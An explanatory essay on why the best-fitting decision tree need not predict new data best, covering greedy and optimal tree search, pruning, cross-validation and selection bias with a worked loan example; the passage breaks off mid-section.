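# Why the model that fits the training data best need not predict new data best

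## What do "best fit" and "best prediction" mean?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program builds a prediction rule, or model, from past cases with recorded outcomes. A bank, for example, may use its old loans to predict which new applicants will repay. The learning method compares many candidate models and keeps the one that agrees best with the records. But the bank already knows how its old loans ended and wants a model for new applicants. The model that fits the old loans best need not be the one that best predicts whether new applicants will repay.

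Decision trees, which predict by applying a short series of tests to a case, are convenient for studying this difference because computers can now find the best-fitting small tree and prove that no other small tree fits better. If that tree predicts badly, the reason cannot be that the search missed a better-fitting one.

Consider ten invented loans, in order of the borrower's yearly income in thousands.

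| Income | 20 | 25 | 29 | 35 | 38 | 42 | 47 | 53 | 57 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | default | default | repaid | default | default | repaid | repaid | default | repaid | repaid |

A small tree predicts default if the applicant's income is at most 40 and repayment otherwise. It makes two mistakes on the training data, at incomes of 29 and 53. A larger tree splits the income scale at 27, 32, 40, 50 and 55. It predicts repayment between 27 and 32, default between 50 and 55, and the same as the small tree everywhere else. It makes no mistakes on the training data. The bank needs to know which tree will better predict whether the next applicant repays.

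The ten loans alone don't show which tree will predict better for new applicants. Suppose that applicants' incomes are spread evenly between 15 and 65, that 80% of those with incomes at or below 40 default, and that 80% of those with incomes above 40 repay. The outcomes at 29 and 53 are then label noise, meaning recorded outcomes that differ at random from what the inputs would lead us to expect. The small tree will misclassify 20% of new applicants. The larger tree makes the opposite prediction for the fifth of applicants whose incomes fall in the two narrow bands, and is wrong for 80% of them. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%.

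Suppose instead that the bands are real. Everyone between 27 and 32 receives a subsidy and repays, everyone between 50 and 55 defaults for some equally consistent reason, and elsewhere the line at 40 separates the outcomes exactly. The larger tree is now never wrong, while the small tree is still wrong about 20% of applicants. This reverses the ranking, even though the loans and the trees are the same as before.

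### Training error, true error and test error

Let $x$ stand for the recorded facts about a case (its features), $y$ for its outcome and $h$ for a model, so that $h(x)$ is the model's prediction. The loss $\ell(y, h(x))$ is the price of a single prediction. For classification the usual choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The training error is the average loss on the $n$ cases used for fitting:

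$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, h(x_i)\big).$$

In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) write the same quantity as the number of misclassified cases divided by $n$. Training accuracy is one minus this share, so maximising training accuracy means minimising the number of misclassified cases.

The true error is the expected loss on a new case from the same source,

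$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, h(x))\big],$$

and the test error is the average loss on $m$ further cases that played no part in fitting or in any other choice about the model. In the loan example the training errors are 20% and 0%. The true errors are 20% and 32% in the noisy world, and 20% and 0% in the world with real bands.

The training error is the only one of these quantities that a learning method can directly minimise. The true error depends on the probabilities behind the data, which are unknown in practice; we could calculate it in the loan example only because we invented the source of the data. A program could search for a model with a small test error, but the test cases would then be part of the fitting data, and the error on them would no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true error. If someone fixes the model before looking at the test cases, the test error equals the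 true error on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/m}$. At a true error of 20%, that is 4 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.4 points with 10,000.

Empirical risk minimisation is the strategy of choosing, from a fixed set of models $H$, the one with the lowest training error:

$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in H} \hat R(h).$$

The true error of $\hat h$ is its training error plus a gap, $R(\hat h) - \hat R(\hat h)$. For a model chosen without reference to the data, the gap averages zero over repeated samples. For $\hat h$ it cannot average below zero, so on average the training error is no higher than the true error. If $h^*$ is the model in $H$ with the lowest true error, then $\hat R(\hat h) \le \hat R(h^*)$ on every sample, so the average training error of $\hat h$ is at most $R(h^*)$, which is at most $R(\hat h)$.

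A gap is not yet overfitting. In lecture notes on decision trees, Riddle (1999) defined overfitting as a comparison: a model $h$ overfits if some alternative $h'$ exists with

$$\hat R(h) < \hat R(h') \quad\text{and}\quad R(h) > R(h').$$

Suppose one model has a training error of 5% and a true error of 15%, and the only alternative has 18% and 20%. The first model has the larger gap between training and true error, but it is still the better choice, so it does not overfit relative to the second. In the noisy loan world, the larger tree does overfit, because the small tree was available and predicts better. The larger tree has the same training error in the other world but does not overfit there, so training error alone cannot distinguish the two situations.

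### The parts of a tree, and greedy building

A decision tree consists of nodes, the first of which is the root. A branching node holds a split, which is a question about one feature such as "is the income at most 40?", and sends each case left or right according to the answer. A case moves down from the root until it reaches a leaf, a node with no split, and the leaf's label is the prediction. Each leaf has the majority label of the training cases that land in it, which keeps training mistakes low. Depth is the largest number of splits on any path from root to leaf. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves and $2^d - 1$ splits, so a tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves and 15 splits. The small loan tree has depth one and two leaves; the larger one can be arranged with five splits, six leaves and a depth of three.

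For a numeric feature, only a limited number of thresholds matter for fit. Every threshold between 38 and 42 divides the ten borrowers in the same way, so programs try only the midpoint between neighbouring values. Thresholds of 39 and 41 have the same training error, but they would give different answers for a new applicant with an income of 40.5.

The traditional way to build a tree is greedy. CART, the standard method of this kind, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, usually judges a split by Gini impurity. For a node with $n$ training cases, of which shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ belong to the two classes, the weighted impurity is

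$$n\,(1 - p_0^2 - p_1^2).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the node, with replacement, have different outcomes. It is zero when all cases agree. The method then runs as follows:

1. Put all training cases in the root.
2. For each feature, sort the cases and compute, at every midpoint, the sum of the weighted impurities of the two groups that the split would create.
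3. Keep the split with the lowest sum and send the cases left and right.
4. Repeat in each new group until its cases all have the same outcome or the tree reaches a size limit.

On the loan data, the root has five defaults and five repayments, so its impurity is 10 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 5. A split at 40 leaves a four-to-one majority on each side and lowers the total impurity to 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2. The next-best splits, at 27 and 55, lower it only to 3.75, so greedy building starts at 40. Within the left group, a further cut at 27 (or equally at 32) lowers the impurity from 1.6 to 1.33. The group still has one mistake, since both new leaves predict default, but the next cut isolates the borrower at 29 and removes the mistake. The same happens in the right group. If nothing stops it, greedy building ends with the five-split tree. Methods such as CART usually then prune the tree by removing some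 of its branches.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the greedy procedure needs little more than a sort of the data and a linear scan for each layer of the tree. However, it never revises a split. With a depth limit of two, the greedy loan tree keeps its first cut at 40 and makes two mistakes whatever cuts follow. A tree that starts at 32 makes only one, because it can separate 29 from the two incomes below it on the left and cut at 40 on the right. But a first cut at 32 gives an immediate impurity of 4.76, which ties for the worst of the nine candidates.

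### How a computer finds the optimal tree

An exact method scores a first split by the best that the subtrees below it can achieve. Trying every tree one by one would be hopeless beyond toy problems, but the search has a structure that helps. Once a split has sent the cases left and right, no decision on the left affects a case on the right, and the mistakes on the two sides simply add up. Write $V(D, d)$ for the smallest number of mistakes that any tree of depth at most $d$ can make on the cases $D$, and $\text{leaf}(D)$ for the number of cases outside the majority class. Then $V(D,0) = \text{leaf}(D)$ and, for larger $d$,

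$$V(D,d) = \min\Big\{\text{leaf}(D),\ \min_{f,\tau}\big[V(D_{f\le\tau},\,d-1) + V(D_{f>\tau},\,d-1)\big]\Big\},$$

where $f$ runs over the features and $\tau$ over the thresholds. This is dynamic programming: the program solves a large problem by combining exact solutions to smaller ones. In the loan example, a first cut at 32 leaves three borrowers on the left, whom one more split can classify without error, and seven on the right, for whom one more split leaves one mistake.

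Some of the smaller problems come up more than once, so a program can store their answers and reuse them. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025), a paper on trees that recommend actions instead of predicting labels, gives a simple example. Checking whether $x_1 \le 2.4$ and then whether $x_2 \le 3.7$ leaves the same cases as checking in the opposite order, so one search serves for both. How much computation this saves is in dispute. Exact repeats become rare when there are many numeric thresholds, and *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) reports extreme cases in which a leading solver examined millions of trees without reusing one stored answer.

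That solver is ConTree, from *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* by Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025). Most of its speed probably comes from skipping splits that cannot improve on the best tree found so far. The skipping relies on a bound that *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* by Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) also proves and uses. Adding $k$ cases to a group never lowers the minimum number of mistakes on it, and raises it by at most $k$. So moving a threshold past $k$ cases can reduce the minimum total mistakes on the two sides by at most $k$. In the depth-two loan problem, the best tree with a first cut at 40 makes two mistakes, and the program has already found a tree that makes one. Moving the cut past a single borrower could at best produce a tie, so the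 program can skip the neighbouring thresholds on both sides. In tests on depth-two trees, the strongest of ConTree's three skipping rules removed 99.6% of the calls to the solver's main subroutine on average, with no loss of optimality.

A similar argument applies to the two sides of a split. If the best tree so far makes nine mistakes and the left subtree must make at least seven, the right subtree can lead to a better tree only if it makes at most one. Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026) prove in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* that discarding branches using such bounds never removes a tree that would improve on the best one found. Much of the running time goes into proving that no better tree exists. On three of the four data sets for which Brita and colleagues describe the progress of a depth-four search, the program found a good tree early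 and then spent most of its time on this proof.

### What sizes are practical

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal tree under a size limit is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every instance in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP. In practice depth is the main obstacle. For $q$ yes/no features and a depth limit $D$, Tu and Fan bound the number of different subproblems by

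$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{\min\{D,q\}} \binom{q}{\ell} 2^\ell.$$

With the 230 yes/no features derived from COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, the formula gives about 106,000 subproblems at depth two and 1.8 billion at depth four. Skipping some subproblems and storing solutions reduces the number actually solved, but that number still grows with depth.

Running times follow the same pattern. On 16 data sets with numeric features, the largest with about 196,000 cases, Brita and colleagues needed at most 136 seconds to find an optimal tree of depth three. Within four hours, they solved 12 of the 16 at depth four, eight at depth five and seven at depth six. Many solvers first turn numeric features into a modest number of yes/no questions, which makes larger data sets manageable. In their 2024 comparison, van der Linden and colleagues used synthetic data in that form and found that optimal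 trees of depth four were practical to compute with up to about 250 features for 100,000 cases, or 150 features for a million.

Optimal trees are harder to find when there are more questions to choose from. Tu and Fan used between 230 and 758 yes/no features on five real data sets and gave an exact solver ten minutes per run. Its median times were 7 seconds at depth two, 98 seconds at depth three and 607 seconds, effectively the time limit, at depth four. At depths five to seven it returned no tree. Zou and colleagues train trees of depth eight on up to 60 million cases, but they fill in the lower parts with CART and guarantee optimality only at depth two. The exact methods in their comparison did not finish at depth eight on the medium and large data sets. The "optimal trees" in published experiments are therefore usually two to four levels deep, sometimes five.

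### Choosing the size and checking the result

Training error doesn't help in choosing the size limit. A larger limit allows every tree that a smaller one allows, so the lowest attainable training error never rises as the limit increases. With Tu and Fan's approximate method, mean training accuracy rose from 80.1% at depth four to 81.0% at depth seven, but test accuracy peaked at depth three on two of the five data sets, depth four on two others, and depth five on the last.

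The usual remedy is to use separate cases for each step. Training data are used to fit the models, and validation data to choose between them, for instance between trees of different sizes, which is called tuning. Test data are used only once, at the end, to estimate the true error of the chosen model. Its validation score can't provide that estimate, because the model was chosen partly for doing well by luck on the validation cases. Anyone who picked depth three for COMPAS based on the test scores above would be using them as validation data, and would need new cases for an unbiased estimate.

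Setting aside a separate validation set is wasteful when data are scarce. Cross-validation instead uses every case for both fitting and validation, in different rounds. In the five-fold version, the analyst divides the cases into five parts. For each candidate tree size, the analyst fits a tree on four parts and counts its mistakes on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for validation. The analyst then picks the size with the lowest average error and fits a final tree of that size to all the cases.

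The test cases have to stay outside this loop. In the 2024 comparison, van der Linden and colleagues first split each real data set into five folds and held one out for testing, then ran five-fold cross-validation within the other four to choose the number of splits. A depth limit of four allows 0 to 15 splits, so choosing the tree's size once requires fitting 16 candidates five times each, or 80 fits, before the final tree is tested.

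### Optimal for what?

A tree is certified as optimal for a particular objective, set of allowed models and data set. Changing any of these can change which tree is optimal.

Which tree is optimal depends on the penalty for each split. Van der Linden and colleagues, in their 2026 study of search strategies, minimise the total loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every split. On the loan data, with a depth limit of three, the five-split tree is optimal when $\lambda$ is less than half a mistake, and the one-split tree is optimal when $\lambda$ is between half a mistake and three mistakes.

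The set of allowed models is often narrower than it sounds. Solvers that need yes/no features can only use thresholds chosen beforehand. For numeric features, van der Linden and colleagues used thresholds at ten quantiles in their main comparison. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (Hu, Chen and Allen, 2026) presents a solver that runs faster because the list of candidate thresholds is reduced before the search. Hu, Chen and Allen show that this reduction can exclude the optimal tree when the tree has more than one level of splits, so their certificates of optimality apply only relative to the reduced list.

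At depth two, the optimal loan tree that starts at 32 has a training error of 10%, against 20% for the greedy tree. If the bands are real, its true error is also 10%, and it beats the greedy tree on new applicants too. In the noisy world, its true error is 26%, and the greedy tree predicts better, with an error of 20%. The proof of optimality is the same in both worlds because it compares trees only on the ten old loans.

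## Why can a pruned tree predict better than a fully grown one?

If a tree's size isn't limited, a greedy algorithm can reach the lowest possible training error without an exact solver. It can keep splitting until the tree makes no training mistakes, except where cases with identical features have different outcomes, because no tree can separate them. Pruning a tree with no training mistakes can only raise its training error or leave it at zero. So if the pruned tree predicts better, the removed branches must have made predictions on new cases worse.

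Many different trees can also fit the same training set perfectly. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) built every tree that fits a small training set without a mistake. Their data had five yes/no features, which allow 32 possible cases, and each training set contained 20 of them. On average, they found 377 perfect trees with eight splits and about 5,069 with thirteen. Only about 67 of the trees with thirteen splits also classified the other 12 cases correctly. All of these trees have zero training error, so training error can't be used to choose among them.

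### What memorising noise costs

Suppose outcomes follow a fixed rule, but each recorded outcome is flipped with probability $q$, independently of the others. Suppose also that each leaf of the fully grown tree holds one training case, and the rule gives the same outcome everywhere in that leaf's region. The leaf copies the recorded outcome of its only case, so its label is wrong with probability $q$.

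Write $w$ for the probability that a leaf has the wrong label. If the label is right, the prediction disagrees with a new recorded outcome only when chance flips that outcome, which has probability $q$. If the label is wrong, the prediction disagrees unless chance flips the new outcome, which has probability $1-q$. The true error is therefore

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,(1-q) = q + w(1-2q).$$

Even the right tree has an error rate of $q$. If a fraction $w$ of new cases reach leaves with the wrong label, the error rate rises by $w(1-2q)$. With one training case per leaf, $w = q$, so the total error rate is $2q(1-q)$. At $q = 0.1$, the fully grown tree is wrong on 18% of new cases and the right tree on 10%.

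If each leaf holds three training cases and predicts by majority vote, the vote is wrong only when chance flips at least two of the three labels. Then $w = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 0.028$, and the true error falls to 12.2%. Larger leaves bring it closer to 10%.

| Training cases per leaf | Average training error | Chance of a wrong leaf label | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 2.8% | 12.2% |
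| 5 | 9.8% | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| Very many | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Training error and true error move in opposite directions down the table. With $q = w = 0.2$, the formula also gives the larger loan tree's 32% error in the noisy world.

The calculation favours large leaves because it assumes that the rule never changes within a leaf. In practice, as a leaf gets larger, it eventually includes cases for which the rule gives different outcomes. The majority vote then suppresses real differences along with the noise. Statisticians call the error from overly coarse regions bias and the error from unreliable leaf labels variance. *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees* (Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, 1997) describes pruning as a trade-off between the two. Averaging many unpruned trees can also reduce variance, without making the leaves larger. According to the textbook section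 *Avoiding Overfitting*, training error usually keeps falling as a tree gains splits, while test error falls to a minimum and then rises.

### Why not simply stop earlier?

A program can avoid the need for pruning by rejecting any split that brings too little immediate gain, but it can then miss splits that help only in combination. Esposito and colleagues give an example with eight cases and two numeric features, which take values of 2, 3, −2 or −3. The outcome is positive if both features have the same sign and negative otherwise. Every possible first split leaves equal numbers of positive and negative cases on each side, so none lowers the impurity. A program that requires a gain therefore stops at the root and misclassifies four cases. Splitting at zero on one feature, and then at zero on the other feature on both sides, classifies all eight correctly.

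Growing the tree first lets us judge a whole branch by what its splits achieve together. But pruning can only delete what greedy building has produced, so it can't repair a bad choice of splits. In the example, all the useless-looking first splits tie or nearly tie, so a greedy program may pick an outer threshold and grow a tree with no leaf worth keeping.

### Cost-complexity pruning

CART prunes by charging a penalty $\alpha$ for each leaf. For a tree $T$ with $|T|$ leaves, the penalised training error is

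$$\hat R_\alpha(T) = \hat R(T) + \alpha\,|T|.$$

A branch is worth keeping if it saves more training error than its extra leaves cost. Let $T_t$ be the branch that starts at node $t$, $r(T_t)$ the share of all training cases that the branch misclassifies, and $r(t)$ the share that a single leaf in its place would misclassify. The branch has $|T_t| - 1$ more leaves than its replacement, so its saving per extra leaf is

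$$g(t) = \frac{r(t) - r(T_t)}{|T_t| - 1}.$$

If a branch with four leaves makes one mistake on 100 training cases, and a single leaf in its place would make four, then $g(t) = (0.04 - 0.01)/3 = 0.01$. The branch is worth keeping if $\alpha$ is below 0.01 and not if it is above.

The method uses this quantity to produce a whole series of trees:

1. Grow a large tree and remove any branch that saves no training mistakes.
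2. Compute $g(t)$ for every remaining branching node.
3. Find the node with the lowest value, known as the weakest link, and replace its branch with a leaf. If several nodes tie, do this for all of them.
4. Recompute the values and repeat until only the root is left.

On the loan data, the full greedy tree has six leaves and makes no mistakes. The branch to the left of the first cut, at 40, has three leaves. Replacing it with a single leaf would misclassify one borrower in ten, the one at 29, so the branch reduces the error rate by 0.1/2 = 0.05 per extra leaf. The reduction per extra leaf is also 0.05 for the right branch, but 0.1 for the root and the lowest splits, so pruning removes the two branches first. This leaves the small tree with its single cut at 40, which makes two mistakes. A single leaf for everyone would make five, so the reduction at the root is now 0.3. The six-leaf tree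 is best for penalties below 0.05, the two-leaf tree for penalties between 0.05 and 0.3, and a single leaf for penalties above 0.3. With ten cases, these thresholds equal half a mistake and three mistakes, and the optimal tree changes at the same thresholds.

Breiman and colleagues proved that, for each penalty on tree size, greedy pruning produces a series of trees that includes one with the lowest penalised error among all prunings of the full tree. Greedy pruning is not guaranteed to match exact search in general. A tree with a different first split may have an even lower penalised error.

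### Choosing the penalty

CART chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation or on a separate set of cases. Each round of cross-validation grows a different tree with its own thresholds for $\alpha$, so CART tests a typical penalty for each tree in the main series. If a tree is best for penalties between $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_{i+1}$, the typical value is $\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_{i+1}}$. For the two-leaf loan tree this is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.12. CART prunes the tree from each round at that penalty, then counts its mistakes on the cases left out. The average across rounds is the error estimate for the two-leaf tree. CART keeps the tree in the main series with the lowest estimate.

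Esposito and colleagues point out that this estimate comes from trees other than the one it describes. It assumes that trees pruned at the same penalty have the same true error even though they grew from different data, an assumption for which Esposito and colleagues see no theoretical reason. The estimate could be biased upward or downward. Their objection is fair if the estimate is read as the true error of the final tree. It matters less if the aim is only to pick a reasonable penalty, because the estimates then need only put the trees in roughly the right order.

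Breiman and colleagues also proposed the one-standard-error rule, which picks the smallest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. They did so because the size of the tree with the lowest estimate varies a good deal from one sample to another. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate, calculated as for a test error. If the lowest estimate is 20% on 100 cases, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the rule picks the smallest tree with an estimate of at most 24%. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, which is doubtful in cross-validation because the trees from different rounds share most of their training data.

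### Depth limits, minimum leaf sizes and penalties

A leaf penalty is only one way to limit size, and every way of doing so can remove real structure as well as noise.

A depth limit, the usual choice in exact solvers, cuts off branches regardless of how many cases they contain or how many mistakes they prevent. Suppose a bank should reject anyone with at least one of five warning signs. A tree for this rule needs only five splits, but they form a single chain, so the tree has a depth of five. A depth limit of four rules out this tree, even though it allows trees with up to 15 splits.

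A minimum number of cases per leaf directly addresses the problem in the noise calculation, because it prevents a single flipped outcome from deciding a leaf's label. The drawback, as Esposito and colleagues note, is that such a rule leaves no room for exceptions. On the ten loans, a minimum of two cases per leaf means that every tree makes at least two training mistakes, whether or not the narrow income bands are real. The effect of a fixed minimum also changes with the amount of data. Among 1,000 loans, each band would contain about 100 borrowers, so a minimum of two would no longer prevent a tree from giving each band its own leaf. It would also do little against noise, since among so many borrowers chance will often flip the outcomes of two neighbours.

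A penalty per leaf lets a tree grow deep where splits reduce error enough and stay shallow elsewhere. But the penalty is the same for every leaf. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, pruning removes a split that adds one leaf to capture a real exception and corrects 0.5% of cases. It does so even in a data set of a million cases, where the exception covers 5,000 of them and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tuning should lead to a smaller penalty in such a data set.

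Another way to limit a tree is to cap its total number of splits. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* treats this as equivalent to a penalty, on the grounds that each penalty corresponds to a tree of some fixed size. But for some sizes, no penalty makes the best tree of that size the sole winner. With a cap of three splits, the best tree for the loan data makes one mistake. It ties with the one-split and five-split trees at a penalty of exactly half a mistake per split, and one of those two beats it at any other penalty. Tuning the cap can therefore produce trees that tuning the penalty would miss.

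### What early experiments found

In 1989 Mingers compared five pruning methods on several data sets, in combination with four measures for choosing splits. Cost-complexity pruning, critical-value pruning and reduced-error pruning did well. Critical-value pruning removes branches whose splits all score below a threshold. Reduced-error pruning works upwards from the bottom of the tree and replaces a branch with a leaf whenever the leaf makes no more mistakes than the branch on a separate pruning set. Mingers found problems with the other two methods, which used only the training data. The splitting measure did not significantly affect which pruning method worked best.

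Esposito and colleagues objected that this comparison was uneven, because the methods that needed a pruning set received it in addition to the training data and so had more labelled cases than the others. In their own study, every method used the same 70% of the data. Methods without a pruning set used all of it to grow the tree. The others grew the tree on 49% of the data and pruned it on the remaining 21%. The last 30% was the test set. They repeated this with 25 random divisions of each data set, for a total of 3,375 experiments with nine variants of six pruning methods.

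With equal data, the advantage of a separate pruning set disappeared. Trees grown on the smaller share were generally less accurate before pruning, and pruning often couldn't make up the loss. This seems to explain convincingly why the two studies disagree, although Esposito and colleagues also used different data sets and only one measure for choosing splits.

Pruning rarely made predictions significantly worse than those of the full tree, and on several data sets it made them better. On three medical data sets, the full tree was wrong more often than a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. In one of these, on heart disease patients in Switzerland, only 6.5% of cases were in the smaller class, and the full tree was more than ten times the size of the best pruned version. The main exception was an artificial task about reading digits from a faulty display, where nearly every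 method that set data aside for pruning made predictions worse. Schaffer had already found other problems on which pruning lowers accuracy.

The one-standard-error rule with cross-validation had the worst record of the nine variants, and Esposito and colleagues concluded that it prunes too much. They defined the right size as that of the smallest tree that made the fewest mistakes on the test set, which no method could have found without seeing the test labels. But on two of the heart disease data sets, trees that were too small by this standard predicted better than trees that were too large.

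Pruning also tends to leave too many branches as the training set grows. Oates and Jensen reported in 1997, from experiments with 19 data sets and five pruning methods, that tree size often rose in proportion to the number of training cases even after accuracy had stopped improving. Discarding training cases at random often gave a much smaller tree that was just as accurate. Label noise would produce this pattern. If chance flips 10% of outcomes, a training set ten times as large has about ten times as many flipped outcomes, and each can lead the algorithm to add a branch. The tree needed to represent the underlying rule stays the same size.

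Exact results show similar growth in unpruned trees. In *AnyDTree*, a bachelor's thesis about a solver for perfect trees, Hosu (2025) used two samples of a data set on survival after breast cancer surgery. The smallest perfect tree has 13 splits for the sample of 56 cases and 28 for the sample of 141. Noise may cause this growth, but a larger sample can also reveal more of a complicated rule.

More data sometimes justify a larger tree. Catlett (1991), in *Overpruning Large Decision Trees*, found that trees grown from very large, noisy training sets were larger and more accurate than trees grown from large subsets of the same data. The extra size accounted for only part of the improvement, because the additional cases also helped the program choose better features to split on and better branches to prune.

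### Is the smallest perfect tree the best predictor?

So far, smaller trees have predicted better because they fit noisy training data less closely. A stronger claim is that the smaller of two trees will usually predict better even if both fit the training data equally well. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations.

Murphy and Pazzani tested the claim on data without noise. In their main experiment, a case was positive if features X, Y and Z were all true, or if A and B were both true. A tree needs at least eight splits to express this rule. For 100 random training sets of 20 cases, they built every tree that classified the training cases perfectly and measured the average error of trees of each size on the remaining 12 cases. Trees with five splits were more accurate than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than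 trees with six. From seven splits to sixteen, the average error rose steadily.

This is partly because a tree with fewer than eight splits can't express the rule. If such a tree is right about all 20 training cases, it must be wrong about at least one of the other 12. To test whether unusual training sets also caused the result, Murphy and Pazzani discarded 31 of the 100 for having unusual proportions of positive cases or feature values. Trees with four splits still did worse than trees with five. When they switched to simpler rules, such as "A is true" or "A and B are both true", the smallest trees were the most accurate.

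They then drew 1,000 training sets for the original rule and compared trees in pairs. The smaller of two randomly chosen perfect trees was more likely to be the better predictor, but there were exceptions that depended on the size of the smallest perfect tree. When it had six splits, a randomly chosen tree with eight splits was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate 21% of the time. Taking advantage of this requires already knowing something about the rule, and Murphy and Pazzani still recommend simpler trees to anyone without that knowledge. In a 1995 follow-up, Murphy found that preferring small trees worked well when the underlying rule was simple, and preferring large ones worked well when it was complex.

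Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, made existing trees larger without changing any of their predictions on the training data. The trees came from C4.5, Quinlan's widely used greedy method. A leaf often covers a region that is partly empty, and C4.5 gives the empty part the same label as the rest. To reconsider that label, Webb's program uses training cases outside the leaf that resemble the empty part in some respect. In one example, a leaf for cases with A at most 5 holds three positive cases, all with low values of B. Elsewhere in the data, all five cases with B above 5 are negative. The program scores each label by $(P+1)/(T+2)$, where $T$ is the number of relevant cases and $P$ is the number with that label. Negative scores 6/7 and positive 4/5, so the program adds a split and labels the empty region negative.

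Webb tried this with both unpruned and pruned trees on 13 data sets, randomly dividing each set 100 times into 80% training and 20% test data. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a significant gain in accuracy and two a significant loss, although most trees grew by about half. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because the random test sets overlap and three of the data sets describe the same patients. Still, if smaller trees generally predicted better than larger ones with the same fit, most of the comparisons should have shown losses.

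Webb stresses that his results don't count against pruning. On a diabetes data set, the unpruned tree had 165 nodes on average and a test accuracy of 70.2%. Pruning reduced it to 112 nodes and raised accuracy to 72.2%. Webb's program then enlarged the pruned tree to 164 nodes, and accuracy rose again, to 72.8%. The unpruned and enlarged trees are almost the same size, so the number of nodes can't explain the difference in their accuracy. It matters more whether a split is based on one or two training cases or on more evidence.

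Computers can now find the smallest perfect tree for many small data sets. Janota and Morgado (2020), in *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths*, translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. They solved more problems when they minimised depth first and then the number of nodes, but the smallest tree of minimum depth isn't always the smallest tree overall.

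*Witty* (Staus, Komusiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster solver for this task. The solver starts with a single leaf, picks a training case that the tree misclassifies, and tries every way to classify it correctly by adding one split and one leaf. Later splits must leave that case in its new leaf, which rules out many trees. If the search finds no perfect tree with a given number of splits, the solver allows one more and starts again. It solved 388 of 700 problems, drawn from 35 data sets, and none of the trees it found had more than 16 splits.

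Staus and colleagues compared these trees on test data with perfect trees from CART and with C4.5 trees that were allowed to make training mistakes. On average, the smallest perfect trees had about one split fewer than CART's and a similar test accuracy. The C4.5 trees had about two splits fewer than the smallest perfect trees, and their test accuracy was about one percentage point higher. The results varied widely between data sets, as three examples show. Each entry gives the average number of splits and the test accuracy.

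| Data set | Smallest perfect tree | Perfect tree from CART | Imperfect tree from C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients after surgery | 9.9 splits, 58% | 14.8 splits, 56% | 1.9 splits, 63% |
| Heart scans | 6.6 splits, 78% | 8.1 splits, 79% | 1.1 splits, 86% |
| Biomedical measurements | 6.3 splits, 89% | 12.2 splits, 83% | 4.7 splits, 85% |

For the surgical patients and the heart scans, most of the splits in the perfect trees were useless or harmful for prediction, and finding the smallest perfect tree didn't help much. For the biomedical measurements, the smallest perfect tree predicted best of the three. The comparison includes only problems the solver could finish, and these tend to be ones where a small tree can fit the data perfectly. Perfect trees would probably look worse on noisier data.

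Some tasks require a perfect fit. Hosu mentions a safety switch on a conveyor belt that must cut the power whenever its sensors show one of several prescribed patterns. The training table is then the specification and contains no label noise, so pruning away even one of these patterns would make the switch unsafe. A smaller tree that still fits perfectly is easier for an auditor to check, and on the 46 problems for which the minimum size is known, CART's perfect trees were about 31% larger than necessary.

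## Can searching harder for the best fit make predictions worse?

Limiting the size of a tree doesn't limit how many trees of that size a program compares before choosing one. When the program compares many trees, the best training score is usually due partly to luck.

### The best of many guessers

Jensen and Cohen illustrated this in 2000 with investment advisers. An investor asks an adviser to predict, on each of 14 days, whether the stock market will close up or down, and hires anyone who is right on at least 11 days. An adviser who only guesses passes with probability

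$$p = \frac{\binom{14}{11}+\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}} = \frac{470}{16{,}384} \approx 0.0287.$$

A test that fewer than 3% of guessers pass seems strict. But suppose that the investor tests $n$ advisers, who all guess independently, and hires the one with the best record if it reaches 11. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one passes is

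$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

This chance is 25.3% for ten advisers and about 58% for thirty. It is lower if the advisers all read the same newsletter, because they will tend to be right and wrong on the same days. Similarly, thirty similar candidate models are less likely than thirty unrelated ones to include one that fits well only by luck.

The winner's score also overstates the winner's ability. A single guesser is right on 7 of the 14 days on average. The best of ten guessers averages 9.8 and the best of thirty averages 10.7, but either winner will average 7 over the next 14 days. Because a record reflects luck as well as ability, picking the best one favours advisers who were lucky during the test, and their luck doesn't carry over to new days. Similarly, when a program picks the tree with the lowest training error, that error usually falls further below the tree's true error the more trees the program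 has compared.

### Why an inflated score need not mean a bad choice

Comparing more candidates doesn't necessarily lead to worse choices. Suppose each adviser has a one-in-ten chance of being skilled, meaning they are right on 80% of days, and unskilled advisers just guess. The investor hires whoever has the best record over 14 days, breaking ties at random.

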